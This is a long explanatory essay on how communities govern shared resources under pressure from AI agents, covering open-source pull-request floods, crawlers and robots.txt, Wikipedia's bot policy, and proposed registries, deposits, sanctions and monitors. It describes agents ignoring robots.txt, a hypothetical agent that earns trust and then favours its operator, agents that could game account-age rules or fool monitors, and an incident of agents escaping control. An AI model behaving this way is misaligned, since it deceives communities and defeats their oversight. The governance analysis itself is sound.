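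Short exclusions followed by readmission closely resemble graduated sanctions, and they worked on real people. But this AI was a central planner that took nothing for itself, and the players could neither talk to one another nor overrule it. The study shows that a capable AI can keep people in line, but it did not test whether people can restrain such an AI, as self-governance would require.

The missing experiment could build on the irrigation game. Four people and one AI agent would share a canal that deteriorates if they neglect it, and the agent's operator would keep whatever the agent earned. The players could talk before each round and agree on rules and graduated sanctions. Some groups would have a weak model and others the strongest available, with the same rights and the same place on the canal, so that only skill varied. Other groups would give the agent first access to the water,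 or hide how much each player took, to separate the effects of power and information from those of skill. The experiment would need many groups, randomly assigned to these conditions, and enough rounds for the agent to find a gap in the rules and for the people to notice and close it.

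## Open-source projects and websites under pressure from AI agents

Open-source software projects governed themselves long before AI agents arrived, so they show how existing rules hold up. Anyone can use or copy the code without leaving less for others, but the people who review proposed changes have limited time. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) treats this time as a shared resource that contributors can exhaust. It behaves like a common-pool resource, because an hour spent on one proposal can't be spent on another, and a project that welcomes outsiders can't easily stop them from submitting proposals.

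### Why effort used to protect reviewers

Most large projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site that Microsoft owns. An outsider who wants to change the code edits a copy and opens a pull request, which asks the project to adopt the edit. Maintainers, the members who look after the official version, judge whether the change is correct and whether it belongs in the software, then merge or close the request.

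Projects could leave this queue open to everyone because writing a request was hard. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes that difficulty as a natural but imperfect filter that also kept some good people out. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database engine Apache DataFusion, saw the effort as evidence that the author cared about the project. He explains in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that the maintainers felt they owed such a person a review.

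If a change takes ten hours to write and one hour to review, one maintainer can keep up with ten people who write code all day. If an agent prepares the same change in six minutes, one person using it can submit enough changes to keep ten maintainers busy.

Inspecting a worthless request also uses up a maintainer's time, which is the resource the inspection is meant to protect. Törbel's official, by contrast, could count the cows without using up any grass.

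### How large the flood is

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, though slower reviewing could also have lengthened the queue. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. The project's automatic tests, which run on every pull request, sometimes waited more than seven hours for a free machine, until the maintainers moved them to the contributors' own GitHub allowances.

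A Linux Foundation survey, reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), suggests that DataFusion is not unusual. The 234 contributors and maintainers surveyed estimated that about a quarter of incoming requests were "slop", the common name for low-quality AI output. People who run projects with more than 50 contributors put it at nearly a third. These figures are impressions, and Zorz describes the category as "low quality or AI-generated", which could include good work written with AI.

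*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and counted only pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in a title or label. It found 1,786, the first from July 2024. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of them, and half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours.

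Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any such requests, and two projects accounted for 42% of the requests. These counts are a minimum, since most maintainers probably close bad requests without labelling them. Some of the growth may come from more people using the word "slop".

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of labels by examining all pull requests in 294 widely used projects. It projects the 2023 and 2024 trend forward and compares the result with 2025. Projects received 6.8% more requests than projected, roughly 520 extra per week across the sample. The share that maintainers merged was only 1% lower overall, but 18% lower for people who contributed just once. The study had no comparison group without AI, so other changes in 2025 could explain part of these differences. The increase is much smaller than the title's comparison to a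 cyberattack suggests, although the data end before the surge at DataFusion.

### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

From April 2019, the maintainers of curl, a tool that transfers data for a vast number of other programs, paid a bounty for each genuine report of a security flaw. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, recounts that the programme confirmed 87 flaws and paid out more than $100,000. The share of reports that were real fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% from 2025.

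The average reward was therefore at least about $1,150, so a report with a 5% chance of success had an expected value of nearly $60. That is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot, even if the sender doesn't know whether the flaw exists.

Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first tried less drastic remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux. A form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used it. Banning offenders did little, because they could open a new account the next day and escape the later loss *L* in the compliance condition. Public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026 the project ended the bounty and so removed the gain *g*, as the villagers who traded with armed caravans had done.

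Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that false reports had practically vanished by the spring. AI models were improving during the same months, so the end of the bounty may not be the reason. The project now receives large numbers of mostly accurate reports, and all of the hundreds that arrived in recent months involved AI. They are hundreds of lines long, and a person still has to check them. Stenberg considers this a harder problem than the slop, because a project that cares about its users cannot ignore a real flaw.

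### Limits, vouching and bans on AI

Open-source projects had always kept their boundaries loose, and in 2026 many began to tighten them. In June, GitHub (2026) let maintainers cap the number of pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. DataFusion set its cap at three. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that a pull request an agent opens for someone counts towards that person's limit. The agent's operator therefore has to choose which of its changes are worth a reviewer's time.

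The cap resembles Törbel's rule about cows, but it applies to accounts rather than households. With a limit of three open requests per account, 167 accounts can keep 500 requests open. Maintainers of AutoGPT and Homebrew praise the caps in GitHub's own announcement, which is not a neutral source. DataFusion's queue was still growing in December, after the project had adopted a cap and several other measures.

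In October, GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts above a chosen age and for people with a chosen number of merged pull requests in the project. Someone who spent a year earning an identity has more to lose than someone who created one in a minute.

Other projects rely on existing members to admit new ones, as Törbel did. Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, lets people take part only after a trusted maintainer vouches for them. This makes new names nearly useless to an agent, but it also shuts out good programmers who know nobody in the project.

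A few communities exclude AI work altogether. Chiang cites Open Source Says No, a catalogue of 221 AI policies at prominent projects. Of these, 24 ban AI-generated contributions and most of the rest accept them with conditions. The wording ranges from a polite request by the photo manager immich to a ban by the code library stb even on bug reports that an AI has analysed. Maintainers have no reliable way to tell whether someone has broken such a rule. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, only 14% of authors had disclosed AI use when they opened the request.

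### Maintainers' own agents as monitors

Automatic tests are the simplest way to monitor without taking up anyone's attention. Pull requests never overwhelmed curl as its security reports did, and Chiang attributes this to the about 200 automatic jobs that each pull request must pass before a person looks at it. Tests work less well against the pull requests that bother Lamb most, whose code runs correctly but solves a problem nobody has.

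About three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey now use AI to help vet submissions. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how the software company Vercel went further with its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues (public reports of bugs or requests for features) and almost 800 pull requests. Vercel set up one agent to reproduce each bug, another to fix it and a third to review the fix. Four weeks later, Vercel said the system wrote 25% to 35% of merged changes and closed 70% to 80% of issues. These figures measure speed, and some of the closed issues may not have been solved.

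The maintainers choose and configure these agents and can switch them off, so this monitoring fits Ostrom's fourth principle better than monitoring by an outsider's software would. But people may stop checking the agents. Lamb has noticed maintainers approving changes apparently because a coding agent approved them, and has begun to re-review approved requests before they are merged into DataFusion. Baltes and colleagues add that a reviewing tool may repeat the mistakes of the tool that wrote the code.

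Vercel's system also changes what a project needs from outsiders. Maintainers once gave attention to newcomers partly because they needed more people writing code. A project whose own agents write the code has less to lose if outsiders leave, much as farmers at the head of a canal need those further down less once they have a concrete dam. MacManus gives the examples of the agent framework Flue and the drawing tool tldraw, which no longer accept outside pull requests. Flue automatically closes each one and turns it into an issue or a discussion.

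### Closing requests and banning accounts

The usual penalty is mild: the request is closed. Baltes and colleagues propose a scale of penalties: return an incomplete contribution with an explanation, then limit the contributor's open requests after repeated violations, and finally withdraw any right to merge code. They have not tested this scale, which is close to Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

Evidence from Raskin and colleagues suggests why the upper steps of escalating penalties might rarely matter. The 1,786 requests in their data came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account made only one, so such penalties have the same weakness here as against roving bandits. Some accounts may belong to the same people, in which case the project cannot tell that an offence is a repeat.

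Offenders often learn nothing from having a request closed. Maintainers gave no reason for closing 439 of the flagged requests, and for another 117 they said only that the work looked AI-generated. It is understandable that tired volunteers don't explain, but in Ostrom's account a small penalty works partly by reminding people of the rule. A wrongly accused beginner has little chance of a hearing unless somebody reads the appeal. Authors protested in only 4% of cases, which may mean that most accusations were right, or that most authors didn't care enough to reply.

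At DataFusion, Lamb uses a script to label "prolific authors" who are probably putting little effort into each request. The maintainers close these authors' requests sooner if the authors ignore questions or paste in an agent's replies. This is sensible because it penalises people for how they treat reviewers, so nobody has to prove that an AI wrote the code.

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which responses they were likely to adopt:

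| Response | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unreviewed | 71% |
| Make contributors show that they understand their change | 67% |
| Require people to disclose AI use | 63% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Require a verified identity or an endorsement | 39% |
| Share the sorting work among more members | 34% |

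The two most popular options need little work from maintainers. Sharing the work more widely is the least popular, although it is the closest to neighbours watching one another.

### Honest newcomers, and projects that AI has helped

Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, plans to review pull requests from people who use the software first, followed by those from earlier contributors, those that other members have approved, and those from accounts more than a year old. Lamb used to favour newcomers, and concedes that they now need a record to get a review and a review to get a record.

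AI also makes it harder to teach beginners. Mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues said that a beginner's mistakes used to show them what the person had misunderstood, but AI now hides those mistakes. One mentor's organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. If fewer beginners become maintainers, the supply of maintainers' attention will eventually shrink, even if the queue looks better in the meantime.

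Some maintainers have had a much better experience with AI contributions over the past year. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI is involved in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. Early attempts patched symptoms and were mostly wrong, but over the past year they have usually been "in the right ballpark". People who would once have filed a complaint now send a fix. De Icaza runs each request through Claude and ChatGPT before reading it and is happy to pay for this.

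Curl has had a similar experience. It will merge code from more authors in 2026 than in any earlier year, including a record number of first-timers, and Stenberg partly credits AI in *Daniel's week* (December 5, 2026). So AI help brought new people into curl in the same year that it made DataFusion's maintainers more suspicious of newcomers. Curl's tests and SwiftTerm's smaller queue may explain some of the difference, but nobody has compared such projects systematically.

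The Godot game engine project rejected a small, tested fix from de Icaza's team after the team disclosed how it had used AI. A contributor who hid their use of AI might have got the same fix accepted. Rules about the origin of code can therefore penalise the people who obey them and leave useful patches in private copies of the project.

### GitHub's part in self-governance

Outsiders built most of the new restrictions these projects use. DataFusion's members discussed a cap and chose the number, but GitHub wrote the software that enforces it. The steering committee of GRASS, a mapping program, did something similar in August. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told the others that they could pick any number from 1 to 1,000. GitHub also lets an organisation set the cap for all its projects at once.

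This is largely how Ostrom thought an outside authority should help, by backing local rules without dictating them. But the projects still depend on GitHub, which has its own interests because it sells Copilot, an AI tool that writes code and opens pull requests. InfoQ (2026) quotes Stefan Prodan, who maintains the deployment tool Flux CD, as saying that hosting platforms have "no incentive" to stop the slop. In May 2025, GitHub introduced AI-generated issues without giving maintainers a way to filter them. The caps that followed a year later weaken Prodan's claim, but the projects had to wait until GitHub was ready to provide them.

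Only the host can see some offences, such as when an account sends one request to each of several hundred projects and so stays below every project's cap. GitHub acknowledged that its caps do not prevent this and said that it was exploring controls across projects. Raskin and colleagues note that another host, Codeberg, changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models, which takes the decision away from individual projects.

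### Crawlers and robots.txt

Websites have had an even looser arrangement with crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that each site keep a text file, robots.txt, listing the parts that crawlers should leave alone. The file is only a request and cannot stop a program that ignores it. The formal standard of 2022 states that the file is no substitute for access control.

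The convention lasted for decades partly because search engines got pages to index and sites got visitors in return. AI services often answer a question without sending the reader to a site. In June 2025, the internet company Cloudflare estimated that Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it referred to a site, OpenAI's about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. Crawler operators still need the pages, but sites have much less reason to allow crawling, and a robots.txt file cannot enforce a refusal.

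Measurements from 2025 show that bots comply with robots.txt only some of the time. Kim, Bock and colleagues tracked 130 self-declared bots on their university's websites for 40 days (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). Bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers were among the kinds that rarely checked robots.txt at all. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, found that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from this problem, but both sets of figures could be too low because bots that pose as ordinary browsers are hard to count.

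In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of ignoring websites' instructions to bots. Cloudflare's staff set up new websites that told all bots to stay away, then asked Perplexity about them and received details of their contents. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling. The second argument relies on a real gap in the robots.txt convention, which dates from 1994 and doesn't specify whether an agent that reads a page for one person counts as a robot or as that person's browser.

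Many sites have since turned to barriers that don't depend on the goodwill of crawler operators. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers and to test a system that charges crawlers per page. Smaller sites often use Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser do a small calculation before it shows the page. A single reader barely notices the delay, but someone who wants millions of pages has to pay for a lot of computing. Anubis thus restores a little of the kind of effort that AI has removed from writing pull requests. Cloudflare's approach is easier to use and more effective for most owners, but it gives one company influence over who can access a great many sites.

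### How Wikipedia admits bots

English Wikipedia has required permission for automated editing since long before language models. A bot's operator applies to a group of volunteer editors and describes the task. Other editors can object, and the bot usually makes a limited number of trial edits before the group decides. Approval covers only that task. The bot has its own labelled account, its operator is responsible for what it does, and any administrator can block it if it malfunctions.

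This is a much stronger boundary than robots.txt, and it fits Ostrom's principles well. Users of the resource decide who enters and can inspect every edit afterwards, and a named person is responsible for each bot. The policy also limits volume, because a bot needs new approval before it can do more. The same policy covers AI agents that edit on their own.

Editors have added rules for AI writing as well. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete an article quickly if it showed clear signs that a language model had written it and nobody had checked it. In March 2026 they barred the use of language models to write or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions such as copyediting.

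The approval process only covers operators who apply. If an agent uses an ordinary account and edits at a human pace, editors can detect it only by its prose or its mistakes, and those clues fade as models improve. The process also doesn't cover bots that only read the site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, reported in April 2025 that traffic from media downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots also caused 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, because they fetch obscure pages that the servers don't cache.

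### The people behind the agents

Very little of this required an agent to outwit anyone. The early floods came from tools that were less capable than a good programmer. These tools did damage because they were fast and new accounts were free.

Most of the agents also had a person with an ordinary motive behind them. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors want a GitHub profile that will impress employers. Lamb thinks most of them mean well and don't realise how a prompt such as "find and fix bugs" affects maintainers. Social pressure can work on people like these, as public shaming partly did at curl, but it gets harder when the person knows little about what the agent has sent. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that many senders can no longer answer a maintainer's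 follow-up questions. Some projects that used to get two or three bug reports a week have received hundreds at once, partly since the release of OpenClaw, a free agent that can find and report bugs on its own.

Curl's recent security reports come closest to a test of superior skill, because AI tools are finding flaws that people had missed for years. Curl published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release. In early December, Anthropic's scanning project sent another 25 findings, all of low severity, and Stenberg's team postponed them until after the next release. The sender was known, the findings were presumably useful and nobody had broken a rule, yet the reviewers still had to ration their attention. Duplicate reports make this worse. Baltes and colleagues describe how different people ran the same AI tools on the Linux kernel and reported the same bugs, until Linus Torvalds called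 the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable".

No case here involves a highly skilled agent trying to deceive a project over a long period, but people have done this. In the xz affair of 2024, a contributor spent about two years earning the trust of an overworked maintainer, then hid a back door in a compression tool that much of the internet relied on. Chiang points out that the new limits would not have stopped this, because the malicious release came from an account the project already trusted. A patient enough agent could also meet GitHub's requirements for account age and merged requests, and could do so in many projects at once.

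## Institutions proposed for people and AI agents, and how much central power they need

Open-source projects mostly improvised their defences after AI agents arrived. Several researchers have tried to design institutions beforehand, usually for groups where agents run by many operators share resources with one another and with people. Most of these designs have not been implemented, and nearly all need somebody to run a registry, hold money or hear appeals.

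### Testing agents together with their rules

X. Angelo Huang, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, that agents can overuse a shared resource together even when each behaves well on its own. Developers usually check models individually, but Huang and colleagues want researchers to test a model inside its institution, meaning the rules, monitors and penalties around it.

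Huang and colleagues concentrate on sanctions because sanctions give rules consequences, but they don't think groups of agents just need more punishment. More punishment is a poor goal, since the Haiku leaders' fines wiped out much of what their groups gained by cooperating. Participants should be able to understand a sanction and accept the authority behind it, and the sanction should fit the offence and be reversible. Huang and colleagues add that humans should have a say in the values of these institutions as long as humans bear the consequences, even if AI systems could design and run the institutions.

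### Controlled markets for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect agents to form a huge trading economy by accident, and would prefer that people design it deliberately. Their main design choice is "permeability", or how much events inside that economy can affect the outside world. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar crash in a highly permeable agent economy could cost people their savings. Giving agents a separate currency, and having people oversee its exchange for ordinary money, would partly shield the outside world from such a crash.

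No single company or government controls how permeable the barrier is, because that depends on everybody's choices. An operator whose agents trade freely across it could gain an advantage over operators who keep theirs behind it. So to build a market meant to solve collective-action problems, a community would first have to solve one itself, by getting operators to keep their agents behind the barrier.

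Tomašev and colleagues also propose an auction for unequal agents, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Every user gets the same amount of the agents' currency, and the agents bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data. The outcome is fair if no user would rather have another user's resources and leftover currency.

Suppose two residents start with 100 credits each and want the same amount of computing time. One has a skilled agent that gets it for 40 credits, and the other's agent pays 60. The second resident ends up with the same computing time but 20 fewer credits, and so would gladly swap. Equal credits remove differences in wealth but not in skill, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid better. They recommend supervised pilot schemes, such as one to allocate water in a farming district, which would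 allow a fairly direct comparison with the canals Ostrom studied.

### What Ostrom's principles leave out

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) uses a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons to look for what Ostrom's principles omit. Parsons held that a lasting society has to secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these tasks into four, giving sixteen kinds of institution. By Ruan's count, Ostrom's principles cover eight, but none of the four concerned with teaching and keeping values.

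A village can leave the teaching of values to families and daily life, since children grow up with the rules. An AI agent gets its values mostly from the company that trained it and the instructions of its operator, and neither answers to the community. If a village's newcomers had all attended a school the village could not visit, its rules would presumably have needed to cover values more fully too.

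Ruan also audited the community around OpenClaw, the free agent program, including its registry of add-ons and Moltbook, a social network for agents. Ruan checked for 64 functions and found at most 12, or 19%. Only one of the 16 functions for preserving values was present. Most of what existed was technical infrastructure, and there was very little active governance.

The percentage is uncertain, because Ruan worked from public documents and other readings of the unclear cases give anything from 17% to 30%. Ruan also acknowledges that the sixteen categories are a way to organise the subject, not a testable claim. A quarter of them concern values, so any theory that takes values for granted will have gaps when measured against them. Ruan's remedy is also circular, because someone must choose who designs the institutions that teach values, and no legitimate institution yet exists to make that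 choice.

### Tying an agent to its operator

A community that wants to exclude or fine an agent first has to find out which agent broke the rule. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that this is unusually hard because agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. Even now, what looks like a single agent is often several running copies of more than one model.

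One way around the difficulty is to identify the operator or developer instead. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that perfect records of what agents did are useless if nobody can connect an agent to the party responsible for it. Srinivasan also wants legislators to settle who pays when several developers' agents cause harm together. They could, for instance, presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

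The technical proposals by Tomašev and colleagues start with an identifier backed by a cryptographic key, which lets an agent prove that two messages came from the same source. Anyone can create the simplest kind without registering, so an identifier alone won't keep an expelled agent out. Agents could also carry credentials, which are signed statements about them. For example, a marketplace could certify that an agent has completed fifty trades honestly, and anyone who trusts the marketplace could check the signature. Regulators could revoke credentials, or even make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. A system that gives each person one vote or one share could also require proof that a unique human is behind each account. Existing methods rely on other verified people or on an iris scan.

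Privacy protections can make graduated sanctions harder to apply. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove, for example, that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget. Such proofs can also stop observers from linking an agent's actions over time. That protects the user but hides repeat offences, which graduated sanctions depend on recognising. An agent might be able to prove that it has a clean record without giving its name, but some trusted body would still have to keep the record.

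Whoever runs the registry decides who may take part. A commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology on a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over shopping agents argues that an agent must always identify itself. It also argues that authority can be shared, with the user deciding whom the agent acts for and the platform deciding where it may go.

*Governing AI Economic Agency* proposes boundaries in which each kind of access has its own rules, which can depend on the agent's properties. A community with a shared archive might let any agent read it, let only agents with a registered operator propose changes, and reserve bulk copying for those with a good record.

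### Newcomers and sealed votes

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines many of these ideas in a protocol for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. New agents have the lowest voting weight, their contributions get extra scrutiny, and they cannot review other agents' work until they have a track record.

These limits weaken an operator who creates many false identities, because the operator's influence grows only in proportion to their number. If, for example, a newcomer's weight were 0.01 and a trusted member's were 1, an operator would need 100 new accounts to match one trusted member. But a program can create thousands of accounts almost for free, and a patient operator can wait until they qualify for more influence. Johnson concludes that a community also needs limits on creating identities and a registration cost that falls on operators. GitHub's limits on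 outsiders' pull requests and its exemptions for older accounts have much the same weakness.

Johnson tested parts of the protocol with 100 simulated agents reviewing 1,000 contributions. Some agents were honest, and others were lazy, broken, malicious or inclined to copy whoever had the best reputation. The table gives the share of accepted contributions that were good.

| Way of deciding | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
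|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full protocol, but reviewers see one another's votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| One agent with a high reputation decides | 69.0% | 62.1% |
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |

Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped more than any other measure. This would be easy to copy and could be valuable where people tend to defer to a very capable agent. But Johnson's agents followed scripts, and some were scripted to copy the most respected voter, so hiding votes was bound to help. Discussion before the vote, which gives the protocol its name, made no detectable difference.

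The results were weaker when Johnson applied the protocol to real human ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X add context to posts. On the 198 notes with the fewest ratings, the protocol matched the official verdict on about three more notes than a majority vote did, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. On the 222 notes with the most ratings, it matched about seven fewer than a majority vote did.

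### Monitors that answer to the weaker members

People can't watch agents that make thousands of decisions in a moment, so Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight. In the first, AI monitors would enforce simple rules and flag suspicious behaviour. In the second, an automated system could freeze an account or a transaction while it gathered evidence. In the third, human experts would handle the most serious or unfamiliar cases. All three layers would use records that nobody can alter.

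The proposal does not specify whom the monitors work for. The weaker members could choose the monitoring system, pay for it from a common fund and keep the power to replace it, in line with Ostrom's principle that monitors answer to the users. They would also need their own access to the records. Ruan warns that people with an economic stake learn more about agents' abilities than those guarding a community's values can, so the guardians must be able to gather information independently.

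A monitor may also share the blind spots of the agent it watches if both run on the same model, according to Johnson. This is a good reason to use a different developer's model for monitoring. Naming one safety lead helped in *Aligning AI Teams*, but nobody in those teams was trying to cheat. It is unknown whether a monitor chosen by weaker members could catch a much more capable agent that was trying to cheat.

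### One offender, from warning to ban

Johnson's protocol also has graduated sanctions. Suppose an agent reviews honestly until other members trust it, then starts approving advertising for its operator's products.

Its reputation is α/(α + β), where α counts good outcomes and β counts bad ones, and both start at 1. After 18 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, the reputation is 19/22, or about 0.86. If its next 10 votes all go against the group's decisions, the reputation falls to 19/32, or about 0.59. The agent therefore loses influence before anyone imposes a penalty. This assumes that the advertising doesn't mislead the other reviewers, because the protocol measures agreement with the group and can't independently check whether the group is right.

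The formal process then runs roughly as follows:

1. The software looks for a pattern in the errors. Random mistakes suggest a fault, and it quarantines the agent, which reduces its influence without recording an offence. If nobody repairs the agent in time, it moves on to the ordinary penalties.
2. This agent's errors consistently favour bad material, so it gets a warning. Its operator can look up the warning at any time.
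3. If it continues, the software limits how much it can submit.
4. It then loses privileges, such as the right to review.
5. Finally, it is out for good.

At the higher levels, the protocol also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it.

Many agents have no memory from one session to the next, so a warning in one session gives them no reason to behave differently in the next. A limit on submissions still works, because the software enforces it whether or not the agent remembers. Johnson calls this containment, as opposed to deterrence. If an agent was casting 500 votes a week and the limit is 50, it can do only a tenth of the damage, and members who have time to check 50 votes can check them all.

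Sanctions have to deter the operator, who remembers them even if the agent does not. An operator who spent a year building up an account may take a warning seriously, but one who can register another agent for free will simply replace a banned one. How well a ban works, as the last step of the process, therefore depends on how well the registry prevents operators from re-registering.

Johnson's simulation provides no support for any of these penalties, because no agent ever broke enough rules to trigger one. The results were identical with sanctions switched off. But the paper also reports that about 3% to 7% of honest or broken agents received wrongful sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with no penalty having been triggered.

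The protocol is also less decentralised than it sounds. One trusted program makes every change of status, so members might depend on whoever runs it even if they vote on everything. Trusted agents arbitrate when a vote is unclear, and human administrators handle the cases that remain in dispute.

### Deposits and other ways to reach the operator

An operator could pay a deposit before its agent is allowed in, and lose the money if the agent breaks the rules. In the compliance condition, an agent with no reputation and no memory has no later loss, *L*. A deposit *D* supplies one in advance, and a self-interested operator complies when

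*g* ≤ *p* × *D*.

If a breach gains 10 and the chance of getting caught is 0.5, the deposit must be at least 20. If the chance is only 0.1, the deposit must be at least 100. A banned operator who returns under a new name has to pay the deposit again.

Deposits work as a price, unlike the low fines in Ostrom's cases, so they must be large when monitoring is poor. A large deposit may be trivial for a rich company but keep out a student. An honest operator could also lose a lot of money because of a software fault or a false accusation.

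Someone has to hold the deposits and could be tempted to keep them. Ruan suggests smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that would seize a deposit automatically. Such a program can detect that an agent took 12 units when the limit was 10, but not whether an agent's clever reading of a vague rule was in bad faith. The disputes where skill matters most would therefore still need a judge.

The philosopher Christian List notes in an interview, Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), that courts can punish a company by taking its assets even when no individual employee is to blame, but that it is unclear what they could take from an AI system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents that act together as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. That would help only if the group had assets to take, and a deposit would ensure that it did.

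Banks could also reach operators. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, notes that payments pass through a small number of institutions. These institutions already have to check their customers' identities and block illegal transfers, and they could do the same for agents. This would catch agents that need money, but not agents that only copy an archive.

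All of this assumes that the operator would rather obey than lose something. Some operators intend harm, and notifying them achieves nothing. The ClawHavoc attack on OpenClaw's registry involved 1,184 malicious add-ons. According to Ruan, the attacker lost no money or standing because the registry had no way to impose either loss.

### The case for a central enforcer

The table shows how much each mechanism relies on somebody with authority over the other participants.

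| Mechanism | Who has to run it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of operators | A body that can verify identities and remove false entries | Wikipedia registers bots, but only those whose operators apply |
| Limits on newcomers | The community, or the platform that hosts it | In use on GitHub, without a controlled comparison |
| AI monitors | Ideally the weaker members | In use in software projects; untested against a more capable cheat |
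| Rate limits and suspension | Whoever controls the software | In use on platforms; never triggered in Johnson's simulation |
| Deposits | A treasurer, a platform or an automatic contract | A proposal only |
| Appeals | Someone independent of both sides | Part of several designs, but untested with very capable agents |

If one authority did all of this, it could solve problems that separate communities can't. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning to turn back because whales are nearby. Ninety obey. The other ten come home with a full catch, and nobody fines them, so fewer boats will turn back next time. Well-behaved agents could lose out in the same way, and training more agents to behave well would not help as long as the few badly behaved ones kept winning. Hobbes prescribed a common power over everyone for this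 kind of situation.

Expulsion is also a stronger deterrent when one authority can apply it across many communities. In the starting case of the compliance condition, an offender gains 10 and expects to lose 18. If the agent works in ten communities, each with its own list of banned operators, a ban from one takes away only a tenth as much. The expected loss falls to 1.8, so the agent expects to gain from the breach. A single shared list brings the expected loss back to 18. Ten separate communities could therefore all fail to deter a breach that one authority would deter, even if each is well run.

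The weak would also be safer from retaliation, because they could report a powerful neighbour to an enforcer too strong to intimidate. It could act much faster than the villagers of Huaynacotas did against their bully.

Experiments with AI agents give this argument some support. In CoopEval, the contracts and mediators that worked best had software to carry them out automatically. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with active enforcement in a simulated market where agents chose how much to produce. Ruan reports that enforcement suppressed collusion in settings where the written ban failed. But the researchers supplied the enforcer, so the experiment didn't test whether agents could police one another.

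Somebody may also have to shut an agent down. When agents escaped control in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, they were still running on OpenAI's computers. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* observes that someone could have switched those machines off if everything else had failed. A vote by the agents' neighbours could not have shut them down.

### Capture, local knowledge and divided powers

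The same reach makes a central enforcer worth capturing. An operator has to persuade or bribe most of ten local committees, but only one body if a single enforcer decides everything. A highly persuasive agent would gain the most from centralizing enforcement. Ostrom's worry about powerful users who can leave enforcement to others also applies here.

If the enforcer is an AI system, people also have to trust its values. Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods* compares relying on one AI system to trusting a king who is supposed to be benevolent. It recommends dividing work among several agents with limited powers, so that safety depends less on the character of any one of them.

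The other main objection is that a central enforcer would lack local knowledge. If it covered thousands of communities, it would often misjudge them, as officials misjudged the farmers of Tanrwan. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a single coordinator could process everyone's preferences. They cite a traffic model in which no plan available to a central planner both served each participant's interests and survived competition. The single decision-maker in Johnson's simulation did worse than a majority vote, but this gives the objection only limited support, because one agent relying on its own judgement is a poor stand-in for a court with staff and evidence.

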